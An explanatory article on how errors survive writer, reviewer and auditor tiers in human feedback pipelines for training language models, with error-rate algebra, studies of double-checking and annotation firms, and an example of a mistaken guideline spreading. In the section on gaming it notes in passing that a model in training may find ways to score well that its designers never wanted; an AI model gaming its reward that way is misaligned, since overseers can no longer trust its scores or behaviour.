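# How errors pass through tiered review in human feedback pipelines

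## The tiers of a human feedback pipeline and the errors they must catch

Human feedback is training data that people create to show an AI model how it should behave, such as written answers, ratings and marking schemes. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns by predicting the next word in huge quantities of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no settled tendency to be accurate or helpful, and much of that tendency comes from human feedback.

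Companies that train models buy this data from contractors, usually through a vendor that finds and manages them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among these vendors, and OpenAI and Meta among the buyers. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Cox's investigation for the news site 404 Media, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), found individual OpenAI projects that can involve more than 10,000 people.

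No client can read everything that ten thousand people produce, so vendors check the work in tiers. A writer produces an item, or unit of work. A reviewer approves, edits or rejects it. An auditor then checks a sample of what the reviewers let through. An extra tier sometimes leaves the data cleaner, but it can also pass an error on untouched or turn a correct item into a wrong one. The outcome depends a good deal on the kind of error.

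### Three forms of feedback

The simplest form of human feedback is the demonstration. A contractor writes a good answer to a prompt (the text a user types), and engineers train the model to imitate it. The model will imitate any mistakes in the answer just as readily.

Comparisons ask less of the contractor, who reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Nobody could rate every answer that a model gives during training, so engineers use the recorded choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer and expresses the prediction as a score. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, a study from Peking University, use the standard formula for linking scores to choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

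probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. It gives 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. During reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A wrong choice in the data therefore also skews the scores of similar answers, including those that no person will ever read.

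One misjudgement can also enter the data several times. Dai and colleagues drew three to six answers for each prompt, which makes three to fifteen pairs. If a writer ranks six answers together and puts the best one last, the five comparisons that include it are reversed.

Rubrics are lists of criteria for grading an answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens writing them to designing a bar exam for lawyers. For *ARCANE* (2025), a system for aligning AI agents, experts wrote 9 to 12 weighted criteria for each task. Basic checks such as "Is the required file present?" carried 20–30% of the weight, factual and logical correctness 40–50%, and clarity, style and usefulness the rest. Language models applied about three quarters of the criteria, and computer code applied the remainder. A bad criterion affects every answer that the machine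 grades with it.

### The path of an item

Suppose a prompt asks whether someone on warfarin, a blood thinner, can take ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A is fluent and reassuring, and says an ordinary dose is fine. Answer B warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist about another painkiller. The item is a rating that compares the two answers, and the right choice is B.

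The writer (vendors also say attempter, tasker or annotator) sees the prompt, both answers and the guidelines, but often does not know which company will use the rating. Mercor's contractors work in secret under heavy non-disclosure agreements, Advisor Perspectives reported. Pay varies a lot. Scale AI's platform Outlier pays by the hour for labelling data, drafting test prompts and grading answers, according to Nieman Lab. Invisible Technologies paid one journalist per task, according to her account in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. Rates for credentialed specialists can exceed $150 an hour, Bianet found.

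Vendors score the writer as well. *Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024), most of whose authors work for the vendor Toloka, lists the usual methods: entry exams, limits on copying and pasting, regular audits, and control tasks. A control task is an item whose correct answer the vendor already knows, placed unmarked among the real work. The vendor can also judge the writer by the reviewers' verdicts.

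Next the item reaches a reviewer, often another contractor, who sees everything the writer saw and also what the writer chose. A reviewer who opens the item with B already ticked only has to decide whether B is acceptable, which is easier than the writer's task. What the reviewer can change depends on the form of the data. A reviewer can do little with a rating except confirm it, reverse it or send it back, but can revise a rubric in more ways. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well models understand office documents, an expert could keep a criterion, modify it, split it in two, merge it with others or delete it, and an independent reviewer then checked the result. Rubrics typically needed two or three rounds of this before they settled.

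Not all projects have separate people for each role. The team of five behind *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of spreadsheet work in finance, had one full-time reviewer, while the other four created items and reviewed part-time. Two people other than the creator usually reviewed each item, and about 40% of the items went through at least one revision. This revision rate does not measure the share of items that were wrong, since a reviewer may send back a sound item for polishing or for no good reason.

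Writers do not always learn why a reviewer marked them down. The instructions Cox obtained for reviewers on OpenAI projects forbid them from telling a writer why they suspect AI use, because an explanation would help people hide it. As a result, an honest writer under suspicion has little to respond to.

The auditor works for the vendor or the client and checks a fraction of the reviewed items. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark for factual completeness for which auditors checked 10% of completed jobs. They accepted or rejected questions with feedback, and returned rubrics with comments for revision. An auditor's findings can count against the reviewer as well as the writer. The client receives the finished data and can refuse it, and usually also decides at the start what the guidelines should require.

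### The three-party check in Safe RLHF

Few companies publish their procedures in any detail, so the account by Dai and colleagues is valuable. In their project, the writers were crowdworkers, the reviewers were a quality-control team at the data vendor, and the researchers were both the auditors and the client.

The vendor tested about 200 candidates using an answer key written by the researchers and kept the 70 who reached the required 90% accuracy. Under the contract, their pay averaged an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly double the local average or a little more. The vendor trained them, assigned the work and collected questions about unclear cases, which its quality team took to the researchers in frequent, sometimes daily, meetings.

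When a crowdworker finished a batch, it went automatically to the quality team, who reviewed it against the researchers' standards. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of the reviewed batch and accepted the whole batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. At least two researchers had to agree to reject a batch. This rule protects the vendor from one researcher's mistaken rejection, but Dai and colleagues describe no similar safeguard against a mistaken acceptance.

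The researchers give two reasons for stopping at 90% agreement. The vendor could neither achieve nor afford complete agreement, and pressing for it might have filled the data with the researchers' own biases. The second reason deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the researchers wrote the answer key for the entrance test, set the standards for the review, and gave the verdicts in the audit. A crowdworker who shared one of their mistaken beliefs would have passed all three.

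Crowdworkers rating the same material agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, yet the researchers approved at least 90% of what they inspected. The quality team may have corrected many labels in between. Researchers are also likely to approve a choice they find defensible, even if they would have chosen the other answer when labelling from scratch. Dai and colleagues do not separate the two effects. To the extent that researchers approved labels they would not have chosen, the 90% measures how many labels were acceptable rather than how many were right.

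### Four kinds of error

The warfarin item can go wrong in four ways, and the tiers are not equally good at dealing with them.

The writer may read both answers properly, prefer B and click A by mistake. People make such slips when they are tired or the form is awkward. The slips are more or less random, and almost any attentive second reader can correct them.

Or the writer may not know that ibuprofen and warfarin are a bad combination, and may pick Answer A in good faith because it is smooth and confident. The monograph *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' preference for fluent but wrong answers as a common source of error in preference data, and suggests countering it with fact-checking and expert labels. A second reader can catch the error only by knowing more than the first or by looking things up. A reviewer with the same gap in knowledge will approve the error, and may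 well reverse a correct choice by a better-informed writer.

Errors can also come from the guidelines. The writer may misread them, as crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF project tended to do at first. They had trouble treating helpfulness and harmlessness as separate questions, so the researchers wrote two guides, one with a range of examples, to explain the distinction. The writer may also read the guidelines correctly when the guidelines themselves are wrong. For example, a rule meant for trivial questions might require raters to mark down any answer that sends the user to a professional. A conscientious writer would follow it and choose answer A, and a conscientious reviewer would follow it and approve the choice. This is a shared error, a mistake that several tiers make because they work from the same source, and only someone with the authority to change the rule can stop it. The experts in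 *APTER* (2026), a training method that uses rubrics, had to look for such errors. When they disagreed with an AI judge about an answer, they asked whether the answer was bad, the judge had decided wrongly, the rubric for that question was flawed, or the criteria used to create the rubric were flawed, each of which called for a different repair.

Gaming means earning pay or a good score by satisfying the check instead of trying to get the item right, much as a model in training may find ways to score well that its designers never wanted. One contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox about ignoring the outputs and choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst one. Deliberately picking the worst is closer to sabotage, but choosing at random is clearly gaming, and it is hard for a reviewer to catch. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so half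 of these ratings look like honest work when seen singly. Having a chatbot do the rating is even harder to spot because the result may be correct; vendors forbid it and have dismissed people for it. A reviewer who judges items one by one can miss both practices, which show up, if at all, in patterns across a person's work, such as speed, repetition and results on planted items.

### Disagreement without error

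In a variant of the example, both answers give the correct warning about bleeding, but one takes two sentences and the other takes ten and includes alternatives and doses. One rater prefers the short answer and another prefers the long one. Neither rater made a careless mistake, lacked knowledge, misread anything or cheated.

Raters often disagree in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a manual analysis of 100 disagreements from each of two datasets. Often the prompt was vague and the two answers reflected different, equally valid readings of it. In other cases, raters wanted different lengths or formats, or disagreed about whether and how the model should have refused. Raters also disagreed when an answer contained a real error that some of them missed or thought mattered less. Disagreement is therefore a reason to look at an item again, but it doesn't by itself prove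 that anyone is wrong.

It helps to know whether the variation is random or systematic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, applies this distinction to causes in the material, the task and the people. If the same person rates an item again a week later, a slip will probably disappear, but a preference for short answers or a misreading of the guidelines will remain. Repetition alone therefore cannot separate a legitimate preference from a persistent mistake, so somebody has to ask the rater for their reasons.

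Sometimes errors come from the question raters are asked. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other complies fully and is well organized. The refusal is more harmless and the compliant answer more helpful, so a rater who may give only one verdict has to decide how to weigh the two qualities against each other. When the researchers asked for a single verdict, agreement among crowdworkers was 61.65%, and the researchers' approval rate fell below 80%. Asking about the two qualities separately raised agreement to 69.00% and 66.53%. This was a real gain, but about a third of the judgements were still in dispute.

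A reviewer who overrules a defensible preference moves the data towards their own taste without correcting an error. If the same few reviewers see every item, the data will move the same way each time.

### Measuring what a tier does

When items have a right answer, three rates describe a tier's work. The catch rate is the share of wrong items that the tier corrects. A reviewer who receives 100 wrong ratings and corrects 60 has a catch rate of 60%. The damage rate is the share of correct items that the tier makes wrong. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that warfarin and ibuprofen interact might change a correct rating of B to A. The residual error rate is the share of all items still wrong after the tier has finished. It can be calculated from the other two rates and the share of items that were wrong on arrival.

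Vendors have every reason to advertise the errors their reviewers catch and little reason to look for the errors they introduce. When most items in a batch arrive correct, a reviewer has far more chances to spoil a good item than to fix a bad one, so even a low rate of introduced errors can undo much of the benefit of review. A tier's catch rate also depends on the type of error. The same reviewer may fix nearly every slip, half the errors caused by lack of knowledge, and none of those caused by a mistaken rule in the guidelines.

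## Calculating how many errors survive each tier

To calculate a tier's residual error rate, call the share of items that arrive wrong e, the catch rate c and the damage rate d. Some of the items that are wrong after review arrived wrong and the reviewer missed them, which makes a share of e(1 − c). The others arrived correct and the reviewer spoiled them, a share of (1 − e)d. So:

error rate after the tier = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

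Suppose, for illustration, that writers get 20% of items wrong, and a reviewer fixes 60% of the wrong items and spoils 2% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 items, 200 reach the reviewer wrong. The reviewer fixes 120 of them, misses 80, and spoils 16 of the 800 correct items. That leaves 96 wrong, or 9.6%. If the reviewer replaces one wrong answer with a different wrong answer, the item counts as missed.

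The second tier starts with errors in 9.6% of items. A second reviewer with the same two rates as the first reduces this to 5.6%, and a third reduces it to 4.1%. Each reviewer reads all 1,000 items, but the first removes a net 104 errors, the second about 40 and the third about 15. The client therefore pays for roughly 10 readings per error removed in the first tier, 25 in the second and 67 in the third.

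### The level at which review stops helping

A tier stops improving the data when the reviewer spoils as many items as they fix. The share fixed is ec and the share spoiled is (1 − e)d. Setting the two equal and solving for e gives:

break-even error rate = d / (c + d)

In the example this is 0.02 / 0.62, or 3.2%. Further tiers of the same kind bring the error rate closer to 3.2% but never below it. The starting error rate affects how many tiers it takes to get near this limit, but not the limit itself.

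If the error rate before review is below the break-even rate, review raises it. Say a project hires pharmacists as writers and they get only 2% of items wrong. In a thousand items, the same reviewer would fix 12 of the 20 wrong ones and spoil about 20 correct ones, so the error rate would rise to about 2.8%. This is a risk wherever a vendor pays specialists to write and generalists to review.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula, written in terms of accuracy, for language models that revise their own answers. They put questions from eight test sets to eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, then asked again for five rounds, showing the model only its latest answer each time. From a single round they estimated how often a model kept a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one.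 They used those two rates to predict how accuracy would change over the rounds, and the predictions fitted closely. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still settled at the same value. When they added a perfect checker, which made the damage rate zero, accuracy climbed to 100%. The experiment supports the algebra better than it supports any forecast about people, because a model asked the same question repeatedly behaves much the same way each time, whereas human reviewers differ in skill and know that others are checking too.

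When reviewers differ, their order matters. Suppose a bold reviewer fixes 90% of errors but spoils 5% of correct items, and a cautious one fixes 50% and spoils 1%. If 20% of items start out wrong, the pair leaves 3.9% wrong when the bold reviewer goes first and 5.5% when the bold reviewer goes last, because no one is left to fix the items the bold reviewer spoils. As a rule, the reviewer with the lower ratio of damage rate to catch rate should go last.

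### When some errors are harder to see

The calculation so far assumes that every wrong item is equally likely to be corrected. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the usual arithmetic for double inspection, which makes the same assumption. If one inspector finds 70% of defects, two working independently should find 91%, and three 97.3%. But reviewers fix slips far more readily than errors caused by a lack of knowledge, which changes the result.

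Suppose the damage rate is zero, and that half the errors are easy, with a 90% chance of correction, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average is still 60%. Of 200 wrong items, the first reviewer misses 10 easy ones and 70 hard ones, which leaves an error rate of 8%, the same as a uniform 60% would give. But the second reviewer sees mostly hard errors, and misses 1 easy one and 49 hard ones. The error rate falls to 5.0%, where equal difficulty would have given 3.2%. The second reviewer has fixed only 37.5% of the remaining errors despite being as good as the first. A vendor who compared their catch rates would probably conclude that the second reviewer was less careful.

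Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, worked out the general result for a different purpose. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate programmers write several versions and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee proved that versions written independently will also fail independently only if every input is equally hard to handle. Otherwise the versions tend to fail together on the hard inputs, and the excess of joint failures equals the variance of the difficulty. For two similar reviewers, this becomes:

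chance that both miss an error = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate

In the example, the average miss rate is 40%, which squares to 16%. The miss rates of 10% and 70% are each 30 points from the average, so the variance is 9%. Adding 16% and 9% gives 25%, and 25% of 200 errors is the 50 found above.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the theory to people looking for faults in programs. They trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test how the program behaved, then had them search two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. The analysis covers 27 checkers and 36 testers. In the first program, all the checkers found one of the faults, but two others were each missed by 78% of them. On average, a checker missed 41.2%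 of the faults. Two checkers would both miss 23.5%, compared with about 17% if their misses were independent. Extending the calculation to a third checker gives 15.2%, more than double the 7.0% expected under independence. The students never saw one another's work, so the dependence came entirely from some faults being harder to find than others.

Adding a different kind of check helped more than repeating the same one. Across both programs, testers working alone missed 48.3% of faults and checkers missed 42.6%. A checker and a tester together would miss only 18.9%, compared with 24.4% for two checkers and 30.6% for two testers. Checkers missed 70% of the faults in the labels for train routes, while testers missed 29%, but checkers did better on the other faults. Sixteen planted faults are too few to apply these percentages to other work, but in general a weaker reviewer can be the better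 addition if they are weak on different things. For the warfarin item, a second reader who looks up each drug interaction would help more than another who judges the answers by how they read.

Difficulty and damage also combine. The table below gives the percentage of items still wrong in four versions of the example. In the versions with unequal difficulty, reviewers fix 90% of the errors in half the items and 30% of the errors in the other half. Both halves start with 20% of items wrong.

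| | After one tier | After two | After three | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty, no damage | 8.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Unequal difficulty, no damage | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Equal difficulty, 2% damage | 9.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Unequal difficulty, 2% damage | 9.6 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 4.2 |

The error rate after one tier doesn't show whether some errors are harder to catch than others. A vendor that measures a single reviewer and extrapolates to three will therefore promise cleaner data than it can deliver.

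### Errors that every tier shares

At the far end of the scale are shared errors, such as those caused by a mistaken rule in the guidelines, for which the catch rate is zero. Let s be the share of all items with such an error. With no damage, the error rate after n tiers is:

s + (e − s)(1 − c)ⁿ

The second term shrinks with every tier, but s stays constant. Suppose 20 of the 200 wrong items in a thousand come from a shared error, and reviewers fix 60% of the others at each tier. One tier leaves 92 wrong items, two leave 49, three leave 32, and ten would still leave the 20 shared errors. Including the 2% damage rate raises the floor from 2% to about 5.2% of all items. An auditor who follows the mistaken rule behind the shared errors will not count them, so the measured error rate will be lower than the true one.

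Reviewers who apply a mistaken rule can do worse than catch no errors, because they also "correct" items that writers got right by ignoring or misunderstanding the rule. For items under that rule, the catch rate is zero but the damage rate, d, is not. The break-even formula therefore gives d / (0 + d), or 100%, and more review pushes all of them towards the wrong answer.

Most dependence between reviewers is partial. Safety analysts for nuclear plants have long had a rough way to allow for it, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the equations. If an operator would fail at a task with probability k when working independently, the probability after an earlier failure is:

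- low dependence: (1 + 19k) / 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6k) / 7
- high dependence: (1 + k) / 2
- complete dependence: 1

If the second reviewer misses 40% of errors overall, the share they miss among errors the first reviewer also missed is 43% under low dependence, 49% under moderate, 70% under high and 100% under complete dependence. If the first reviewer has left 80 wrong items, the second would leave 34, 39, 56 or all 80 of them, compared with 32 under independence. The 50 left in the example of unequal difficulty fall between the results for moderate and high dependence.

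The equations are useful for estimating how bad things could get, but their weights are guesses. Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a technical basis for the weights and that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Their own estimates of the dependence between pairs of actions, from student operators on a reactor simulator, range from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures, so the range is no more reliable than the old weights, but it gives some reason to try the pessimistic values.

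### When reviewers rely on one another

This arithmetic also depends on people working just as hard whether or not someone else is checking. Psychologists call it social loafing when a person puts less effort into a shared task, especially if nobody can tell who did what. The largest body of evidence on double-checking comes from hospitals, because many require two nurses to verify a dose before giving it.

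*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these. The nurses complied almost every time, but only 36 of the checks, or 1.0%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which is called a primed check. Where the policy applied, the odds of an error were 11% lower with double-checking, but this was not significant, as the range of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check averaged 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

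The finding is uncomfortable for annotation vendors because a reviewer who opens a rating with the writer's choice already ticked is also doing a primed check. It doesn't show that double-checking is useless, because the range of uncertainty includes a worthwhile benefit and 36 independent checks are too few to judge independent checking. When nurses double-checked a dose voluntarily, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps a check works better when someone has a reason for it, or perhaps careful nurses both ask for more checks and make fewer errors. An observational study cannot separate these explanations.

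Other hospital research has not settled whether double-checking reduces medication errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found thirteen studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, still describe the evidence as limited and mixed. They give several reasons for weak checks, including that nurses come to treat them as routine, that each checker may leave the responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses hesitate to question a senior. A contractor reviewing a credentialed specialist's work is in much the same position as the junior nurse.

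Laboratory experiments can measure effort directly. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. People who had a partner and expected only a team score made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their findings combined, these pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. Cymek also cites two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did.

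Those partners worked at the same time, whereas reviewers in a pipeline work one after another. Cymek's own experiments are closer to a pipeline. Participants searched blurred images that resembled mammograms for a rare letter E among similar letter Fs. In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, and working in pairs didn't lead anyone to loaf. Individuals working alone found 39.8% of the targets and pairs found 70.9%, slightly more than two independent people would, although the pairs also raised more false alarms.

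In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from a partner, but Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for the first three quarters of the session and then stop, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, though the difference between second inspectors and solo workers could be chance. Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than either group. In the final quarter, pairs still found 67% of the targets, far more than individuals. First inspectors knew that someone would see their marks and didn't slacken, which is mildly reassuring about writers.

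So an extra tier usually keeps some of its value, but how much depends on the conditions. Cymek reviews an earlier study of document checking in which second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had gone first, but not when the first person was less reliable. In another study, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked substantially less while also doing other tasks. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found that a person's place in a chain of checks could strengthen or obscure their sense of accountability, and that accountability made people both slower and more accurate. Review is therefore riskiest when a hurried reviewer sees the work of a usually reliable writer and has no individual score.

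Suppose that adding a second reviewer cuts each reviewer's catch rate by a quarter, from 60% to 45%, in line with the loss in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. If all errors are equally hard to catch and each reviewer makes 2% of correct items wrong, the two reviewers leave 8.7% of items wrong. A single reviewer at full effort leaves 9.6%, so adding the second lowers the error rate by less than one percentage point, instead of the four points it would if both still caught 60%. If both catch rates fell to about 41%, the second reviewer would not lower the error rate at all.

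### Where to spend first

In the most realistic row of the table, difficulty is unequal, reviewers spoil 2% of correct items, and two tiers leave 7.4% of items wrong. A client with money for one improvement should usually start with the writers. If better training halves writers' hard errors, the final error rate drops to 5.1%. Halving their easy errors instead hardly changes the rate, because reviewers already fix nearly all of them. Training for writers should therefore concentrate on the errors that reviewers miss. Removing a shared error at its source helps even more, since no later tier will correct it.

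Raising the catch rate on hard errors from 30% to 45%, for instance by giving reviewers reference works and time to use them, would bring the final error rate to 5.5%.

When 20% of items arrive wrong, lowering the damage rate by one point prevents as many final errors as raising the catch rate by four points, because there are four times as many correct items to spoil. But if the damage rate is already only 2%, there is little left to gain from lowering it, and halving it brings the final error rate to 6.2%. Improving the catch rate therefore takes priority in this case, but when data arrive nearly clean, a client should reduce damage before paying for anything else. Requiring reviewers to give a reason for each change is a cheap way to begin.

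Independence between reviewers can reduce errors more than any of these. If the second reviewer fixed 60% of easy and hard errors alike, the final rate would be 5.6%, and if their strengths were the reverse of the first reviewer's, it would be 3.8%. Independence comes fourth only because it is hard to achieve. Hiding the first verdict removes one source of dependence, but two people with the same background and guidelines will still miss many of the same things. A client who already has a different kind of check, such as a drug-interaction database, should use it sooner.

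A third reviewer of the same kind would leave 6.4% of items wrong, even if all three kept up their effort. The client would have to pay for every item to be read again, and this would help less than halving the damage rate of its two current reviewers.

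## Writing the guidelines, and how a mistaken rule spreads

Later tiers will not correct an error they share, so a client should take more care over the guidelines than over anything else in the project. A mistaken rule usually suits the cases its writer had in mind, but contractors then apply it to cases the writer never considered.

The rule in the warfarin example was to mark down answers that send the user to a professional. It could easily have started with a client who was tired of a model telling people with paper cuts to see a doctor.

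### One rule, followed through the tiers

Suppose the project rates 1,000 pairs of answers a week. In 200 of them, the better answer rightly refers the user to a pharmacist, doctor or lawyer. Of the 100 writers, 40 apply the new rule literally and choose the worse answer in these cases. The other 60 assume the rule covers only trivial questions and choose the better one. Five of the ten reviewers enforce the rule, and the other five accept either choice.

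Reviewers therefore send back half of the correct ratings on the affected items. A writer can't easily tell a reviewer's mistake from their own, and after a few rejections many people will do whatever gets approved. Suppose that each month half of the remaining holdouts start following the rule. Then 70 writers follow it after one month and 85 after two.

Meanwhile the vendor needs new reviewers and promotes writers with an approval rate of at least 90%. If reviewers approve 90% of everyone's other ratings, a writer who follows the rule has an approval rate of 92% and one who ignores it has 82%, so every new reviewer is someone who follows the rule. Once the new reviewers have replaced the five lenient ones, nobody approves a correct rating on these items, and by the end of the third month 95 writers follow the rule.

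Two writers picked at random agree on an affected item if both follow the rule or both ignore it. If p is the share who follow it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| | Writers following the rule | Affected items rated correctly | Agreement on affected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 60% | 52% |
| After one month | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| After two months | 85% | 15% | 75% |
| After three months | 95% | 5% | 91% |

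Agreement would also be 91% if only 5% of writers followed the rule, but then 95% of the ratings would be right. A manager therefore can't tell from the agreement score whether most writers are following the rule.

If writers get 90% of the other 800 items right, their overall accuracy falls from 84% to 73% over the three months, while overall agreement rises from 76% to 84%. These figures are for the ratings before review. The finished data are less accurate, because the reviewers now reverse the few correct ratings that remain.

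Promotion is the most speculative step in the example, since vendors publish little about how they choose reviewers. Approval rates are also a doubtful guide to a worker's quality. *Crowd Guilds*, a field experiment by the Stanford Crowd Research Collective, had online workers rate one another's work without knowing whose it was. These ratings predicted a worker's accuracy better than approval rates did. But peers who had all learned the same mistaken rule would presumably still rate one another highly for following it.

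### Who settles a doubt

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied how people who label images decide what a label means. They spent several weeks at two firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and interviewed 24 people there and elsewhere in the industry. A reviewer in Buenos Aires, whom they call Elisabeth, said that when she couldn't answer an annotator's question, she asked the team leader, who asked the quality analysts, who asked the client. At both firms, people took their doubts to a superior more often than they discussed them with one another. When asked about quality, they mostly said it meant doing what the client expected.

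On an earlier project, Elisabeth had felt sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along. She may have been, but a client's decision shows only what the client wants, and nobody at the firm was in a position to ask whether the client had made a mistake.

Annotators may accept a doubtful rule without question, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that the guidelines are sound. In a project in Sofia, the client wanted annotators to sort faces by ethnicity and offered seven labels: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. About 98% of the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no label for people from there. Yet the annotator who managed the project said nobody had asked a question about it, and the others called the labels obvious.

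Miceli and colleagues chose firms with a clear hierarchy, partly because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there. The firms' annotators were young people from poor neighbourhoods, refugees and migrants, who may have had more to lose by arguing than a pharmacist paid a specialist's rate. So the study is better evidence of how deference works than of how common it is among people who rate chatbot answers.

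The consequences can take a long time to surface. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States, who worked in fields such as health and conservation. The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a data problem compounds and later does harm. According to the summary *Sambasivan et al. 2021 — Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI*, 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a project. These figures include data problems of every kind, so they don't measure how often guidelines are to blame.

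Many contractors never learn the guidelines properly. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. When vendors set an estimated time for a task, more than half of the workers felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways workers lack control over their work. A union that campaigns for these workers may well hear from the unhappiest of them, so the industry-wide figure could be lower than 87%. A poorly trained writer who doesn't understand how their work is scored has to work out the rules from rejections, and so will learn whatever the reviewers believe, including any mistakes.

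### Agreement as a target

Managers often treat agreement among annotators as proof of quality, including some who know it isn't. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, nine of them as managers. Seven described calculating how far their annotators agreed, and four of the ten acknowledged that high agreement doesn't necessarily mean the labels are correct. Teams often pursued high agreement anyway because they felt that outsiders would not accept their data without it. One interviewee complained of "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing.

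Another interviewee had looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The speakers kept interrupting one another, and the annotators couldn't tell whether to count an exchange once or three times. To raise agreement, the team decided to label longer stretches of text. This worked, but it slightly changed what the team was measuring, because a remark repeated within one stretch now counted only once. The interviewee believed that hearing a claim five times affects listeners more than hearing it once.

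Low agreement can mislead managers too. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers treated low agreement as a sign of bad work and rejected large numbers of annotators without paying them. Widespread disagreement more often means the instructions are ambiguous or the items lack necessary information. In the example above, the writers in the minority were right, so dismissing them after the first month would have been a mistake.

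All ten interviewees were researchers in North America, and none worked for a vendor. A vendor has to satisfy a client, not a journal, but if the client asks for an agreement score, the temptation is probably at least as strong for the vendor.

### What firm rules and feedback do well

Independent judgement can't settle every question. On another project in Sofia, annotators outlined damage in photographs of cars. They had to decide where a dent ended and how severe it was, and a model can't learn much if each annotator decides differently. The client supplied step-by-step instructions with example pictures, and when the labels diverged, the firm called its remote annotators in for what it called "alignment meetings". Its founder told Miceli and colleagues that most problems came from different interpretations or a poor understanding of the task rather than laziness.

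The firm in Buenos Aires had no such rules when a prospective client asked it to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and left the categories to the annotators. They argued over whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category, and a quality analyst admitted that the team was trying to guess what the client would value. Annotators at both firms said that clear instructions made their work easier. The written guides in the Safe RLHF project met the same need. When a rule is right, pressure to comply improves the data. If 95% of writers follow it instead of 40%, accuracy on the items it covers rises by the same amount.

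Feedback from a reviewer can also make people better at the work. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write six reviews of products they owned. Some received no feedback, some judged their own reviews against a checklist, and some received an expert's comments along with the same checklist. On a scale of 1 to 9, the expert gave an average of 5.69 to reviews written without feedback, 6.01 to those written after expert feedback, and 6.35 to those written after self-assessment. The difference between the two kinds of feedback could be due to chance. Ratings rose by about a quarter of a point per review among the self-assessors and did not rise among workers without feedback.

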